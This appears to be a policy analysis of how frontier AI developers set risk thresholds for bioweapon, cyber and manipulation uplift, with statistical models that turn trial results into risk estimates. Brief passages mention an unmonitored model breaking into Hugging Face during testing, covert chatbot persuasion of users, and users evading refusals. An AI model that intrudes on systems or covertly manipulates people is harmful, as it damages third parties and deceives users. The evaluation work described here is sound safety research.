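The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. It names four risks that they must assess: CBRN weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Companies set their own risk tiers, which must be measurable and based on capabilities, though they can also take risk estimates into account.

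| | Biology | Cyber attacks | Persuasion or manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Enough help for a novice to create a known threat | Automated attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | No threshold |
| Anthropic | Significant help with known or novel weapons | No threshold | No threshold |
| Google DeepMind | Uplift that adds severe expected harm | Uplift that adds severe expected harm | Ability to change beliefs and behaviour enough to add severe expected harm |
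| EU code | Company sets its own tiers | Company sets its own tiers | Company sets its own tiers |

None of these thresholds specifies how large an effect a human trial would have to find. The numbers that do appear describe the size of a disaster. The Preparedness Framework covers events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote separately to meet the EU code and a California law, includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A broader definition of disaster brings more scenarios into the assessment, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a risk ratio of 1.4 in a laboratory trial is acceptable.

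### Where realistic use comes in

Under OpenAI's testing rules, evaluators use the highest-capability settings, the best available tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses. They try to approximate what the adversary in OpenAI's threat model could elicit from the model. OpenAI treats even this result as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

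Full elicitation is different from forced engagement. A team can elicit nearly all of a model's capabilities without recruiting novices, and novices in a trial can spend eight weeks at a laboratory bench and still use the model badly. OpenAI relies mainly on automated tests that it can repeat for each new model. Laboratory studies are among the "deep dives" that its internal safety group can request as further evidence. The group then makes an overall judgement, so no single trial determines whether a model has reached a threshold.

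Realistic use matters more when OpenAI chooses safeguards. It asks whether malicious users could get past refusals, whether monitoring would catch them in time, and whether it could restrict access to trusted users. OpenAI can therefore rate a model High in biology even if hardly any of its users want a weapon, because users' intentions affect how it releases the model but not how it rates the model's capability.

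OpenAI may also adjust its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released an equally capable model without comparable protection. Among other conditions, the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

The newer documents put more emphasis on the probability of harm. To meet its legal obligations, OpenAI now estimates the severity and probability of harm from CBRN weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control. Since February 2026, Anthropic has committed to publishing reports that quantify risk across all its deployed models. Both companies' estimates require assumptions about who would use a model and how, and a trial's effect size does not provide that information.

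### Persuasion leaves OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as a potentially catastrophic risk. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* summarizes the framework as limiting the deployment or development of models according to their risk level, so a high enough persuasion rating could have kept a model from being released.

The April 2025 version dropped the persuasion category. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet its criteria for inclusion, which require a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm to be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

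OpenAI did not specify which criteria persuasion fails. Severity is probably one, because the definition counts only deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, and a manipulated election need not cause any of them. A gradual shift in opinion might also fail the last criterion. OpenAI did not argue that people would refuse to talk to a persuasive chatbot, so its decision does not show that it considers exposure low.

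OpenAI said it would rely instead on its ban on political campaigning, its rules for model behaviour and its investigations of influence operations. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi criticized the new version for downgrading and excluding key risk areas.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers manipulation again, along with the other three risks in the EU code. But OpenAI set no tiers for manipulation and described its approach as exploratory. It argued that monitoring after release may address influence operations better than testing models beforehand.

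The field evidence somewhat supports this view, because monitoring, unlike a survey experiment, can show whether anyone is running a campaign. However, a company can only monitor the use of its own service, and it may find a thousand fake accounts without learning whether they changed anyone's mind. If the company itself were the persuader, as in the scenario Velez and colleagues tested, its monitoring would not protect the public.

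Anthropic also relies on usage rules. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes a new section on deceptive campaigns. The section bans fake accounts, attempts to hide who is behind a message, and building the tools for such operations, whether or not a campaign persuades anybody. Anthropic wrote it after finding that state media, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and news sites.

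### Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A model reaches it if someone could misuse the model to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm at severe scale.

The threshold combines a model's effect on people who interact with it and the harm that would follow. Forced conversations can provide evidence about the effect. But the amount of harm also depends on how many people would have such conversations, which Google DeepMind's test could not measure because it required at least five turns from everyone. A large effect in the test therefore cannot show by itself that a model has reached the threshold.

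The researchers also could not ethically cause serious harm, so they measured small changes in beliefs and behaviour, such as signing a petition or placing a small bet, as an indication of what might happen with higher stakes. Inferring a risk of severe harm from these changes requires further judgement. The test still played a part in Google DeepMind's safety process. The company first published results in its model card and safety report for Gemini 3 Pro, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* expands on them.

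Google DeepMind also counted how often the model used manipulative tactics. The company regards manipulation as harmful even when it fails, because the manipulator tries to bypass the other person's reasoning. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, prohibits manipulative techniques only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

The researchers found no consistent relationship between the number of tactics a model used and how much people changed their minds. A developer who cares about outcomes therefore has to test the model with participants, not just count tactics, and then work out how many people would encounter the model outside the test.

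### Amazon's numerical rule

Amazon went further than the other companies in quantifying its standard. Gupta and colleagues specified who would take part, what they would plan and how large an improvement would count as material.

Amazon measured uplift for people with some relevant training, excluding complete beginners and experts. Biology participants needed at least one college-level course in a relevant subject, and could be studying for a biology degree but could not have finished it. The attacker in the chemical, biological and radiological scenarios acted alone with $7,500, while the nuclear scenario involved a smuggler with $75,000.

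Experts scored each plan on measures such as accuracy, completeness and the chance of delivering the weapon. For Amazon to call the uplift material, at least one measure had to meet two conditions:

1. The improvement is statistically significant at the 5% level after a correction for testing many measures.
2. The improvement is at least 10% of the measure's range, which means 10 percentage points for an estimated probability.

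The measure had to pass both tests twice, once for plans written from scratch and once for revised plans.

Correcting for multiple tests and requiring a second significant result makes false alarms unlikely but increases the chance of missing a real effect. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, so with 25 measures, for example, each result would have to be significant at the 0.2% level. In biology, 49 people planned with the model from the start and 90 planned without it. At that level, a comparison of this size would have 80% power only for an effect of at least about 0.7 SD, compared with about 0.5 SD without the correction. Requiring a second significant result further increases the chance of a miss.

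The 10-point minimum also suits common outcomes better than rare ones. If a model raises the estimated chance of delivering a weapon from 1% to 8%, the chance is eight times as high, but the increase is only 7 points and fails the second condition. An increase from 50% to 60% passes, although the chance rises by only a fifth. The first plan could still trigger the rule through another measure, such as technical accuracy. But a developer worried about rare disasters would want a minimum ratio as well as a minimum difference.

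Amazon had three supporting criteria. At least 10% of the plans or conversations that experts rated had to contain expert-quality instruction, and over 70% of the plans had to involve scientific or technical instruction from the model. For the third criterion, Amazon compared the experts' estimates of how often the plans would succeed with thresholds based on how often known past attempts had led to real attacks.

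The plans for all four weapon types met the two criteria about instruction, in most cases by wide margins. Only the radiological plans also met the requirements for material uplift and for successfully delivering a weapon and causing mass casualties. A threshold based on whether the model gives expert-quality advice would have treated all four domains alike, even though the model made a material difference in only one.

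### Reasons to test at full engagement

The strongest reason for using results obtained at full engagement is that the dangerous users are the ones who persist. Most people who open a chatbot have no interest in a weapon, and most who are curious would presumably give up after a few refusals or failed experiments. Averaging in the results of people who gave up would make the model look safer without making an attack any less likely. This is why OpenAI aims its evaluations at the high end of what it expects attackers to get from a model.

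Users also get better at working with models. Agents available in April 2026 solved the RAND challenges that had defeated nearly all human participants a few months earlier. A developer who had treated the human result as the limit of what AI could do for an attacker would have been wrong within months. Anthropic admitted a similar problem with its own tests in 2024. Some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as generating several answers and keeping the best, though it thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low.

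A developer that runs its model on its own servers can respond to such discoveries by adding filters or banning users. If a developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, it cannot take back the copies, and later users can remove the safeguards and train the model further on whatever they like. For this reason, OpenAI includes extra training in its tests if it plans to release the weights. The relevant user for such a model is the most capable person who could use it during the years it can still be run, rather than the average user in the first month.

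Full engagement can also support a safety margin. If people given every advantage still cannot complete a dangerous task, evaluators can reasonably infer that ordinary users would do no better. Success under these conditions doesn't show that ordinary users would also succeed, because it may depend on the advantages. OpenAI makes a related distinction between tests that can rule out a capability and evidence that a model has it.

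OpenAI applied this reasoning to Astra. On August 7, 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out that the model met the Critical threshold. The company tightened security and paused activities that did not meet the new requirements. By September 1, further tests had convinced it that Astra did meet the threshold. If OpenAI had waited for that evidence, it would have spent more than three weeks developing the model under weaker controls.

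### False alarms and their costs

Taking precautions whenever a danger can't be ruled out works best when tests are precise. A small human trial will often fail to rule out a large effect even if the model has none. Suppose a fraction q of people succeed at a task with or without AI. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a risk ratio of R, using a 95% confidence interval, a trial needs roughly this many people per group:

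n = 2 × ((1 − q) ÷ q) × (2.8 ÷ ln R)²

About 6% of participants in the Active Site trial completed all three core tasks. At that success rate, a trial would need about 510 people per group to rule out a doubling, almost seven times as many as Active Site had. If costs rose in proportion to the number of participants, it would cost about $13 million instead of $1.9 million. If a company treated a threshold as crossed whenever its trial couldn't rule out a doubling, its decision would depend as much on the size of the trial as on the model.

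Amazon's rule requires clear evidence of uplift, while OpenAI may act because it lacks clear evidence of safety. The same inconclusive trial could therefore lead OpenAI to add safeguards and Amazon to conclude that the trial found no material uplift. The burden of proof a company chooses can matter more than whether the participants were paid.

Safeguards also burden people who mean no harm. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring of its most capable models adds about 20% to the computing they require. OpenAI introduced it partly because an unmonitored model had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing, so the cyber threshold does not account for all of the added computing. Biology filters can block legitimate scientists who ask the same questions as an attacker.

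Monitoring can also conflict with privacy. Some businesses pay for an arrangement in which Anthropic keeps none of their data, but detecting sophisticated misuse can require looking at patterns over time. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a planned system that stores the necessary data in cloud infrastructure controlled by the customer. More than 100 customers helped design it. The system may reduce the conflict, but Anthropic has to build it and customers have to wait for it, even though very few of them pose the risk that makes it necessary.

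### Thresholds that every model crosses

A threshold becomes less useful for comparing models when all the leading ones have crossed it. This is especially likely to happen with OpenAI's biology threshold because its baseline is the tools of 2021, and as models improve, almost all of them will look much more helpful than a 2021 search engine. The fixed baseline prevents a company from calling a dangerous model safe merely because last year's model was nearly as dangerous, but it can't show how much risk the newest model adds.

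Anthropic has had a similar difficulty with its threshold for AI research. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Instead of relying on that judgement alone, Anthropic began writing reports on the sabotage risk of its more capable models.

Once a model has crossed a threshold, its developer needs to know whether the safeguards are good enough and what the next model adds. The developer would learn neither from another trial showing that novices do better with AI than without it. Researchers could measure what a new model adds by giving the control group the previous model.

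Anthropic also found a precise safety margin hard to maintain. Its earlier policy mentioned a sixfold "scaling buffer", meant to keep a model safely below a threshold while training continued. In 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish such a buffer, and that its methods could not predict one with confidence. It relied on observations and rough predictions instead.

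### Why a paid novice is not an upper bound

The argument for a safety margin works only if the test result is close to the most that an attacker could achieve. Trials with paid novices do not meet this condition, because participants must work alone for limited hours and may use the AI poorly, even though they get equipment that an attacker might never obtain.

An attacker with a relevant degree and a year to practise could do much better than these novices. Amazon excluded such people from its study. This makes sense if the threshold concerns novices, but a result below that threshold provides little reassurance about a trained microbiologist. It also doesn't put an upper bound on what a novice could achieve with an agent that did most of the computer work.

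Full elicitation comes closer to an upper bound on what a model can do, although OpenAI is right not to treat it as one. It cannot measure how well a person would carry out the model's instructions. For physical tasks, a developer needs to know the limits of both the model and its users, and requiring participants to attend 39 sessions does not establish either.

### Mass persuasion

In a persuasion campaign, the persuader is persistent, but the target is free to leave. Developers should therefore test the strongest prompts and training methods a campaign might use, but they have no reason to assume that every target will read a thousand words about tax policy. Forced conversations are useful for comparing persuaders, but they give poor estimates of how many people those persuaders would influence.

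The total harm also depends on how many people are exposed. A threshold based only on the effect of the open conversation in the UBI trial would be triggered by a situation that most chatbot users never encounter. Elections and voting accounted for only about 0.5% of US conversations in one week of Claude use, according to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026).

The argument about released weights is weaker here too. A campaign could keep using a downloaded model for years, but it would still have to find an audience. When a company runs the model itself, the company or an outside auditor can often detect a change in behaviour and respond before the effect grows large. An election is an exception, because nobody can run it again after discovering a problem.

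That exception is a reason to keep measuring persuasion before release, but it doesn't justify treating the effect measured under forced engagement as the effect to expect after release. OpenAI was justified in separating persuasion from risks that could kill thousands of people at once. But relying mainly on monitoring goes too far, because monitoring can't cover models that people run themselves or influence by the company doing the monitoring. Google DeepMind's threshold is better in principle because it includes both effects and harm, but the company would need evidence about exposure to apply it.

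### Weapons and cyber attacks

For biological weapons, the case for full engagement is much stronger. A single capable group can cause the harm, so the measured effect should not be reduced just because most people would never try. Field evidence could come only after an attack. False alarms are also easier to accept at OpenAI's High level, which triggers extra safeguards rather than a ban on release. A rule that halts development should require stronger evidence, or at least a quick way to check the first result.

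Developers should run trials with trained people, teams and capable agents, which would provide a better safety margin than paying complete beginners for another month. Results from novices are still useful for a threshold about novices, but it is misleading for a company to use them to reassure the public about attackers in general.

Cyber attacks are harder to place in one category. Criminals attack companies every day, so developers can learn from real misuse and adjust their safeguards, at least for models they host. False alarms at the High level are therefore easier to avoid than in biology. At the Critical level, a model might find flaws in many important systems before defenders could repair them, so relying on early incidents to show that the threshold was too high would risk serious harm. Full elicitation of an agent also costs little compared with an eight-week human trial, so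 a developer has little excuse for testing with a small computing budget when an attacker could easily afford more.

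## Converting an effect size into an estimate of risk

A trial may show that people succeed 1.42 times as often with AI as without it, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much harm the release would cause. Estimating that harm requires combining the result with numbers the trial cannot measure, such as how many people would attempt an attack or, for a persuasion experiment, how many voters would hear the argument.

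### Two models

For mass influence, a simple model is:

people persuaded = people reached × effect at the dose they accept × share that lasts

The people reached are those who receive the argument. The effect is the average change in their support, in percentage points, after they read as much of the argument as they choose. The share that lasts is the fraction of that change that remains when they vote. If 100,000 people receive an argument that raises their support by an average of 5 points, and two-fifths of the change lasts, the argument gains 2,000 votes.

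All three terms have to describe the same people and the same dose. The naive discount didn't meet this requirement in the UBI trial, and it would have overstated the covert effect about fivefold.

An estimate for a company's pro-UBI campaign should also leave out existing supporters and use the effect on everyone else, because the campaign would gain votes only from people who did not yet support UBI. The chatbot in that trial argued against each participant's existing view, so it argued against UBI with supporters. Velez and colleagues found a covert effect of 0.057 SD on opponents of UBI and 0.022 SD on supporters, although they had not planned this comparison in advance.

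For misuse, the model compares two products:

added harm = (attempts × success rate × harm per success, with AI) − (attempts × success rate × harm per success, without AI)

An attempt is a serious effort by one person or group to carry out an attack. The success rate is the share of attempts that cause the intended harm, and harm per success is the average number of deaths or financial loss from a successful attack. Multiplying the number of attempts by the success rate and the harm per success gives the expected harm. The risk a model adds is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it, which excludes harm from attacks that would have succeeded anyway.

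### A hundred attempts, with and without AI

Suppose that attackers make 100 attempts a year, that 1% succeed without AI, and that every success does the same harm. These inputs are invented, but the risk ratio of 1.42 (interval 0.74 to 2.62) comes from the laboratory trial of paid novices by Hong and colleagues.

| Risk ratio | Successes in 100 attempts | Change from 1 | Successes in 120 attempts | Change from 1 |
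|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 0.74 | −0.26 | 0.89 | −0.11 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.20 | +0.20 |
| 1.42 | 1.42 | +0.42 | 1.70 | +0.70 |
| 2.62 | 2.62 | +1.62 | 3.14 | +2.14 |

With 100 attempts, the expected number of successes rises from 1 to 1.42, but the interval for the change runs from a small decrease to an increase of 1.62. The right-hand columns add an entry effect, in which AI leads more people to try. If attempts rise by 20%, the central estimate of extra successes rises by two-thirds, from 0.42 to 0.70.

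The trial could not have detected an increase in attempts, because the researchers decided how many people would attempt the tasks. A larger trial would estimate the risk ratio more precisely but still would not measure how many more attacks people would attempt with AI. Even if AI made no attacker more likely to succeed, 20% more attempts would mean 20% more successes, so a trial that fixes the number of attempts can understate the risk.

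People drawn in by AI may be less able than those who would have tried anyway. If the 20 newcomers succeed half as often as the others, the total is about 1.56 instead of 1.70. AI could also reduce attempts, for instance by making some other crime easier and more attractive, but nobody has measured whether AI raises or lowers the number of attempts.

Applying 1.42 to a 1% success rate also assumes that the ratio carries over, rather than the gain in percentage points. For growing cells, the trial found a ratio of 1.25 and a gain of 13.5 percentage points. Applying the ratio to 1% gives 1.25%, while adding the gain gives 14.5%. The ratio is more plausible because on the trial's harder laboratory tasks, where fewer than a fifth of people succeeded without AI, the differences were only about −2 to +6 points.

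The figure of 1.42 also describes one typical task, while an attack requires several. If AI multiplied the chance of success at each of three tasks by 1.42, and the gains compounded, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by almost 2.9. Hong and colleagues' estimate for the three core tasks is 1.32. AI hardly helped with one of them, and people who succeed at one task often succeed at the next.

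### A close election

The influence model is easiest to judge against an election margin. Suppose 10 million people vote and one side is losing by one percentage point, or 100,000 votes. If 50,000 people switch to the losing side, the result is a tie.

The table uses three doses. In the UBI trial, covert remarks shifted the vote in a hypothetical ballot by 1 point among everyone assigned, or about 2 points per person reached. The researchers measured this at the end of the eight weeks, so it already includes some fading. For an open conversation about a presidential candidate, 3 points is generous, because Lin and colleagues found roughly that gap between chatbots arguing for opposite sides in the United States. About a third of that effect remained after a month, which leaves 1 point. An open conversation about UBI had a 21-point effect. If 40% of it lasted a month, as in the 2025 experiments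 by Hackenburg and colleagues, 8.4 points would remain.

| Dose | Lasting effect per person reached | Votes if 1% reached | Votes if 10% reached | Votes if 50% reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert remarks about a little-discussed policy | 2 points | 2,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Open conversation about a candidate | 1 point | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Open conversation about a little-discussed policy | 8.4 points | 8,400 | 84,000 | 420,000 |

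Four of the nine combinations would close the gap, but all four require the chatbot to reach at least a tenth of the electorate. Reach tends to fall as dose rises. In the best-documented cases of campaigns texting voters in 2026, only about 1% replied, so open conversations belong in the 1% column and would gain between 1,000 and 8,400 votes.

Covert remarks can reach more people. If a third of voters regularly used one company's chatbot, and a third of those users encountered the argument, as happened in the first five weeks of the UBI trial, about 11% of the electorate would receive it. That would gain around 20,000 votes, enough to overturn a margin of less than 0.4 points. The reach would be much lower on a subject that people seldom bring up, such as abortion.

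The estimate of 20,000 votes is very uncertain. At 10% reach, the trial's confidence interval (−1.6 to 3.7 points among everyone assigned) corresponds to anything from 31,000 votes lost to 73,000 gained. This range includes effects large enough to overturn a one-point margin, but none large enough to overturn a three-point margin.

### Averages and the most capable attackers

An average works well for elections because nobody can cast more than one vote, however thoroughly a chatbot persuades them. Once an evaluator knows the average effect on the people reached, it doesn't matter much which of them changed their minds. (Where they live can matter, as in a race decided by a few districts.)

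A single attacker, by contrast, can cause all the harm. Suppose novices make 90 of the 100 attempts and succeed 0.2% of the time, while skilled attackers make the other 10 and succeed 8.2% of the time. The overall success rate is still 1%.

| | Successes by novices | Successes by skilled attackers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.18 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| AI triples the novices' success rate only | 0.54 | 0.82 | 1.36 |
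| AI doubles the skilled attackers' success rate only | 0.18 | 1.64 | 1.82 |

A trial with novices would measure a risk ratio of 3 for the AI in the middle row and 1 for the AI in the bottom row, even though the AI in the bottom row adds more than twice as many successes.

Risk can also be concentrated among the attackers who persist longest. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) draws on a survey of biosecurity experts and skilled forecasters. The median respondent gave a graduate in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) a 0.8% chance of making a virus after three months of effort, 3.5% after six months and 7% after a year. Respondents thought only about 5% of would-be attackers would keep going for a year. Righetti calculates that they would account for 63% of the successes. The laboratory trial ended after eight weeks, before most of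 those successes would occur.

Righetti also points out that most novices would give up within six months. To raise their overall success rate much, AI would have to help them succeed before then. An evaluator therefore needs to measure separately how much AI speeds up people who would soon quit and how much it helps those who would keep going.

### Models of biological attacks

Righetti's report, published by the research organisation GovAI, contains the most detailed public attempt to turn a biology trial into an annual risk. It covers individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic. The model multiplies six factors:

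1. the number of people with enough education and money
2. the share who could make a virus in a laboratory
3. the share of those who could also obtain materials and avoid detection
4. the share who would try in a given year
5. the chance that a release causes an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths
6. the number of deaths in such an epidemic

In the main scenario, a trial shows that AI raises the share of STEM graduates who succeed in making an influenza virus from 1% to 11%. AI also helps people write a satisfactory plan for the attack. Righetti estimates that this would raise the annual probability of an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1.0%, with a 90% range from 0.15% to 13%.

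Attempt rates are among the weakest inputs. Righetti judged that in about two known cases in 30 years, STEM graduates might have pursued an epidemic weapon if they could, which suggests around 0.01 attempts per million STEM graduates per year. Attempts to assassinate US presidents gave a rate about ten times higher, and survey answers for STEM graduates ranged from 0.01 to 100 per million. Righetti settled on 0.03 per million for STEM graduates and 0.3 per million for people with laboratory-based biology PhDs, who may be more aware of the option and more confident of succeeding.

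To model an entry effect, Righetti doubles the attempt rate for everyone except the PhDs, reasoning that people who expect AI to help them succeed may be more willing to try. Multiplying the report's central estimates gives an annual risk of about 1.1% with this doubling and 0.7% without it. The doubling accounts for nearly half of the estimated increase, but no trial has tested it. Righetti warns that ignoring such interactions may lead to a large underestimate.

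Success rates were slightly better supported by evidence. Righetti knew of no public study of how well novices perform in a laboratory, so combined earlier expert estimates with the survey and checked them against error rates in fields such as surgery. Righetti was later a senior author on the Active Site trial, which supplied some of the missing data.

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimates rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year. They had read Righetti's reasoning and numbers before giving their own, so their estimates are weaker evidence than independent ones would be.

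Righetti's central estimate of deaths rises from 2,000 a year to 14,000, but these figures are medians from simulations. The ranges extend much further above the medians than below them (1,000 to 305,000 in the AI scenario), so the averages must be higher. If the simulated values follow a lognormal distribution, which is common for quantities that vary by orders of magnitude, the average is about four times the median. A threshold based on expected harm, such as Google DeepMind's, should be compared with the average.

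Righetti also concludes that the scenario would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which mentions thousands of deaths. This comparison is loose because OpenAI's definition concerns how bad an event would be, while the extra 12,000 deaths a year is an average that includes many years in which there would probably be no attack.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the overall risk directly for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Righetti's survey data come from the same respondents, so the two studies don't independently confirm each other.

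The institute later tested how much a real trial result would change such estimates. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 77 forecasters, 65 of whom answered again after learning the Active Site results. At first, the median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%.

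Forecasters also estimated the risk if a repeat of the trial found more uplift. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate was 0.7%. If half of the novices succeeded, it was 1.3%. A fivefold increase in success roughly doubled the forecast risk.

One explanation is that novices account for only part of the risk, since the definition of a human-caused outbreak included laboratory accidents. If novices contributed 0.1 of the original 0.3 percentage points, multiplying that part by five would give a total of 0.7%, and multiplying it by ten would give 1.2%. This fits the forecasts well, but a group's median forecasts need not follow any single formula.

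The survey is also a reason to be careful with expert estimates of success rates. The median virologist predicted that 30% of novices would complete the core tasks with only the internet, more than four times the actual 6.6%. Superforecasters predicted 8%. Knowing the laboratory work well did not guarantee a good forecast, though the difference between the groups is uncertain because there were only 17 virologists.

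### Models of cyber attacks

Cybercrime happens every day, so modellers have more to work with. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. For one kind of ransomware attack on small and medium-sized companies, the estimate without AI is:

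10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The 6.4% is the product of the chances of completing each step, such as 65% for moving through the victim's network and 90% for collecting data. Murray and colleagues took these inputs from company surveys, security firms' reports and past cases, then had an expert review them. Data on failed attacks are scarce because attackers don't publicize their failures and victims may not notice them.

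They could at least check the result against a known total, which nobody can do for a model of engineered epidemics. If everyone in such criminal groups earned about as much as the model implies, ransoms worldwide would come to roughly $600 million a year. One estimate put actual payments in 2024 at $813 million.

To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers asked nine cybersecurity experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular benchmark tasks. Murray and colleagues separate volume uplift, the increase in the total number of attempts, from efficacy uplift, the increase in the chance that an attempt succeeds. A trial with assigned participants can measure only efficacy uplift. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, including the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed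 100%, but it still means that experts agree least about the inputs that a trial leaves out.

Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine models. For the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented experts. On the model both groups assessed, the humans expected much larger increases in risk, in some cases more than ten times as large.

Oddly, the simulated experts' estimates also suggested that AI available in 2025 reduced the risk in two of the nine scenarios. Some of their written reasons were plausible, such as tools that mislead skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower ranges than in the estimates without AI, and cutting off the highest values lowers the average even when the most likely value stays the same. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Their models also leave out safeguards and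 any response by defenders.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes SaferAI's method and another that uses networks of linked probabilities to set risk thresholds. All these models depend heavily on judgement for now. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that the US nuclear regulator has long used expert estimates too, and predicts that uplift studies will replace some of these estimates for AI. Such studies can replace estimates of success rates, but attempt rates would have to come from investigations of real attackers.

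### A decision rule

Because these inputs are so uncertain, a developer should compare the whole plausible range of harm with its threshold, not just the central estimate. If the whole range lies below the threshold, the evidence supports release without extra safeguards. If the whole range lies above it, the developer should act. If the threshold falls inside the range, the evidence does not settle whether the harm would exceed it.

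Suppose a developer will accept at most half an extra success a year in the example with 100 attempts. If the number of attempts stays fixed, AI reaches that limit at a risk ratio of 1.5. If AI also increases attempts by 20%, it reaches the limit at a ratio of 1.25, because 1.2 × 1.25 = 1.5. Both ratios lie inside the interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the trial doesn't show whether AI would exceed the limit in either case.

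Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds some amount. If the uncertainty about the risk ratio is roughly lognormal, the chance of exceeding the limit is about 41% with 100 attempts and 63% with 120. The trial could not measure an entry effect, but one that raised attempts from 100 to 120 would make exceeding the limit more likely than not.

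A non-significant result is evidence of safety only if the study could have detected an effect that matters. The Active Site trial had fewer than 80 people per group. At its completion rate, researchers would need about 1,500 per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a ratio of 1.5 when AI has no effect, and about 4,900 to rule out 1.25.

The same trial can still rule out a larger effect. A 95% interval for AI's effect on the share of people who completed the core tasks runs from a drop of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 7. That excludes the 10-point rise in Righetti's scenario, at least for novices using mid-2025 models for eight weeks, but not a doubling. Developers should therefore decide which effect matters before they see the results. Gupta and colleagues likewise recommend setting the criteria in advance and keeping preliminary warning signs separate from confirmed findings.

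When the range includes the threshold, a developer may be able to decide whether to add a safeguard by comparing its cost with its benefit. Righetti values the 12,000 extra deaths a year at about $100 billion, so a safeguard that prevented a tenth of them would be worth $10 billion a year. If the true number of deaths were a hundred times smaller, the safeguard would still be worth $100 million a year. A developer that can add it for less than that does not need a more precise estimate first.

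## Proposals for measuring realistic use

Forced engagement sets in advance some of the weakest inputs to these risk estimates, such as how many people an argument reaches. Researchers have suggested several ways to measure these inputs, but they first have to decide which period they want to know about.

Paskov and colleagues, a RAND-led team, conducted their 16 interviews in July and August 2025 and published them in March 2026. One expert complained that people often conflate how well users apply AI to a task now with how well they would apply it a few years after a model's release, when they have had more practice. Any method that observes ordinary users measures current use, but safety decisions usually depend on later use. The problem is most serious for misuse, which seven of the 16 studies examined.

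### Letting participants decline or stop

The simplest change to a standard trial is to add groups with more freedom. Suppose researchers pay everyone the same fee. One group must discuss a policy for ten minutes, a second must start the conversation but can leave at any time, and a third can decline altogether. If opinion moves by 10, 7 and 1 points compared with a control group, making people stay accounts for 3 of the 10 points and making them start accounts for 6. The transcripts also show how much conversation people choose to have.

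Letting participants stop could make AI look more useful in an uplift study. Suppose that when novices have to keep working, 30% succeed with AI and 25% succeed without it, a risk ratio of 1.2. If they could leave with full pay, perhaps 60% of the AI group would continue but only 30% of the control group. If those who continue are as able as those who leave, 18% of the AI group and 7.5% of the control group would succeed, a ratio of 2.4. In RAND's cyber trial, AI seemed to help novices most at the start, which is some reason to expect this.

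Each new group needs roughly as many participants as each existing one, so adding two groups to a two-group trial doubles its size. The design also covers only part of the gap between trials and real use, because even the people who decline have signed up for a paid study and set aside the time. Their choices don't show how many people a campaign would reach outside the study.

### Encouraging people instead of assigning them

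In a randomized encouragement design, researchers give some people a reason to use an AI system, such as a free subscription or a suggested topic, and do not encourage the rest. Participants can choose not to use the system, or use it for their own purposes. The researchers estimate the complier average causal effect from how much the encouragement changes uptake and outcomes. This estimate is imprecise if the encouragement changes few people's behaviour.

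The UBI trial shows how large this problem can be. When few participants were encountering the subject, Velez and colleagues added an economics story and suggested topics for everyone. Before that, about 32 additional people in the covert group encountered UBI each week. At that rate, about 40% would have encountered it by the end, but 60% actually did.

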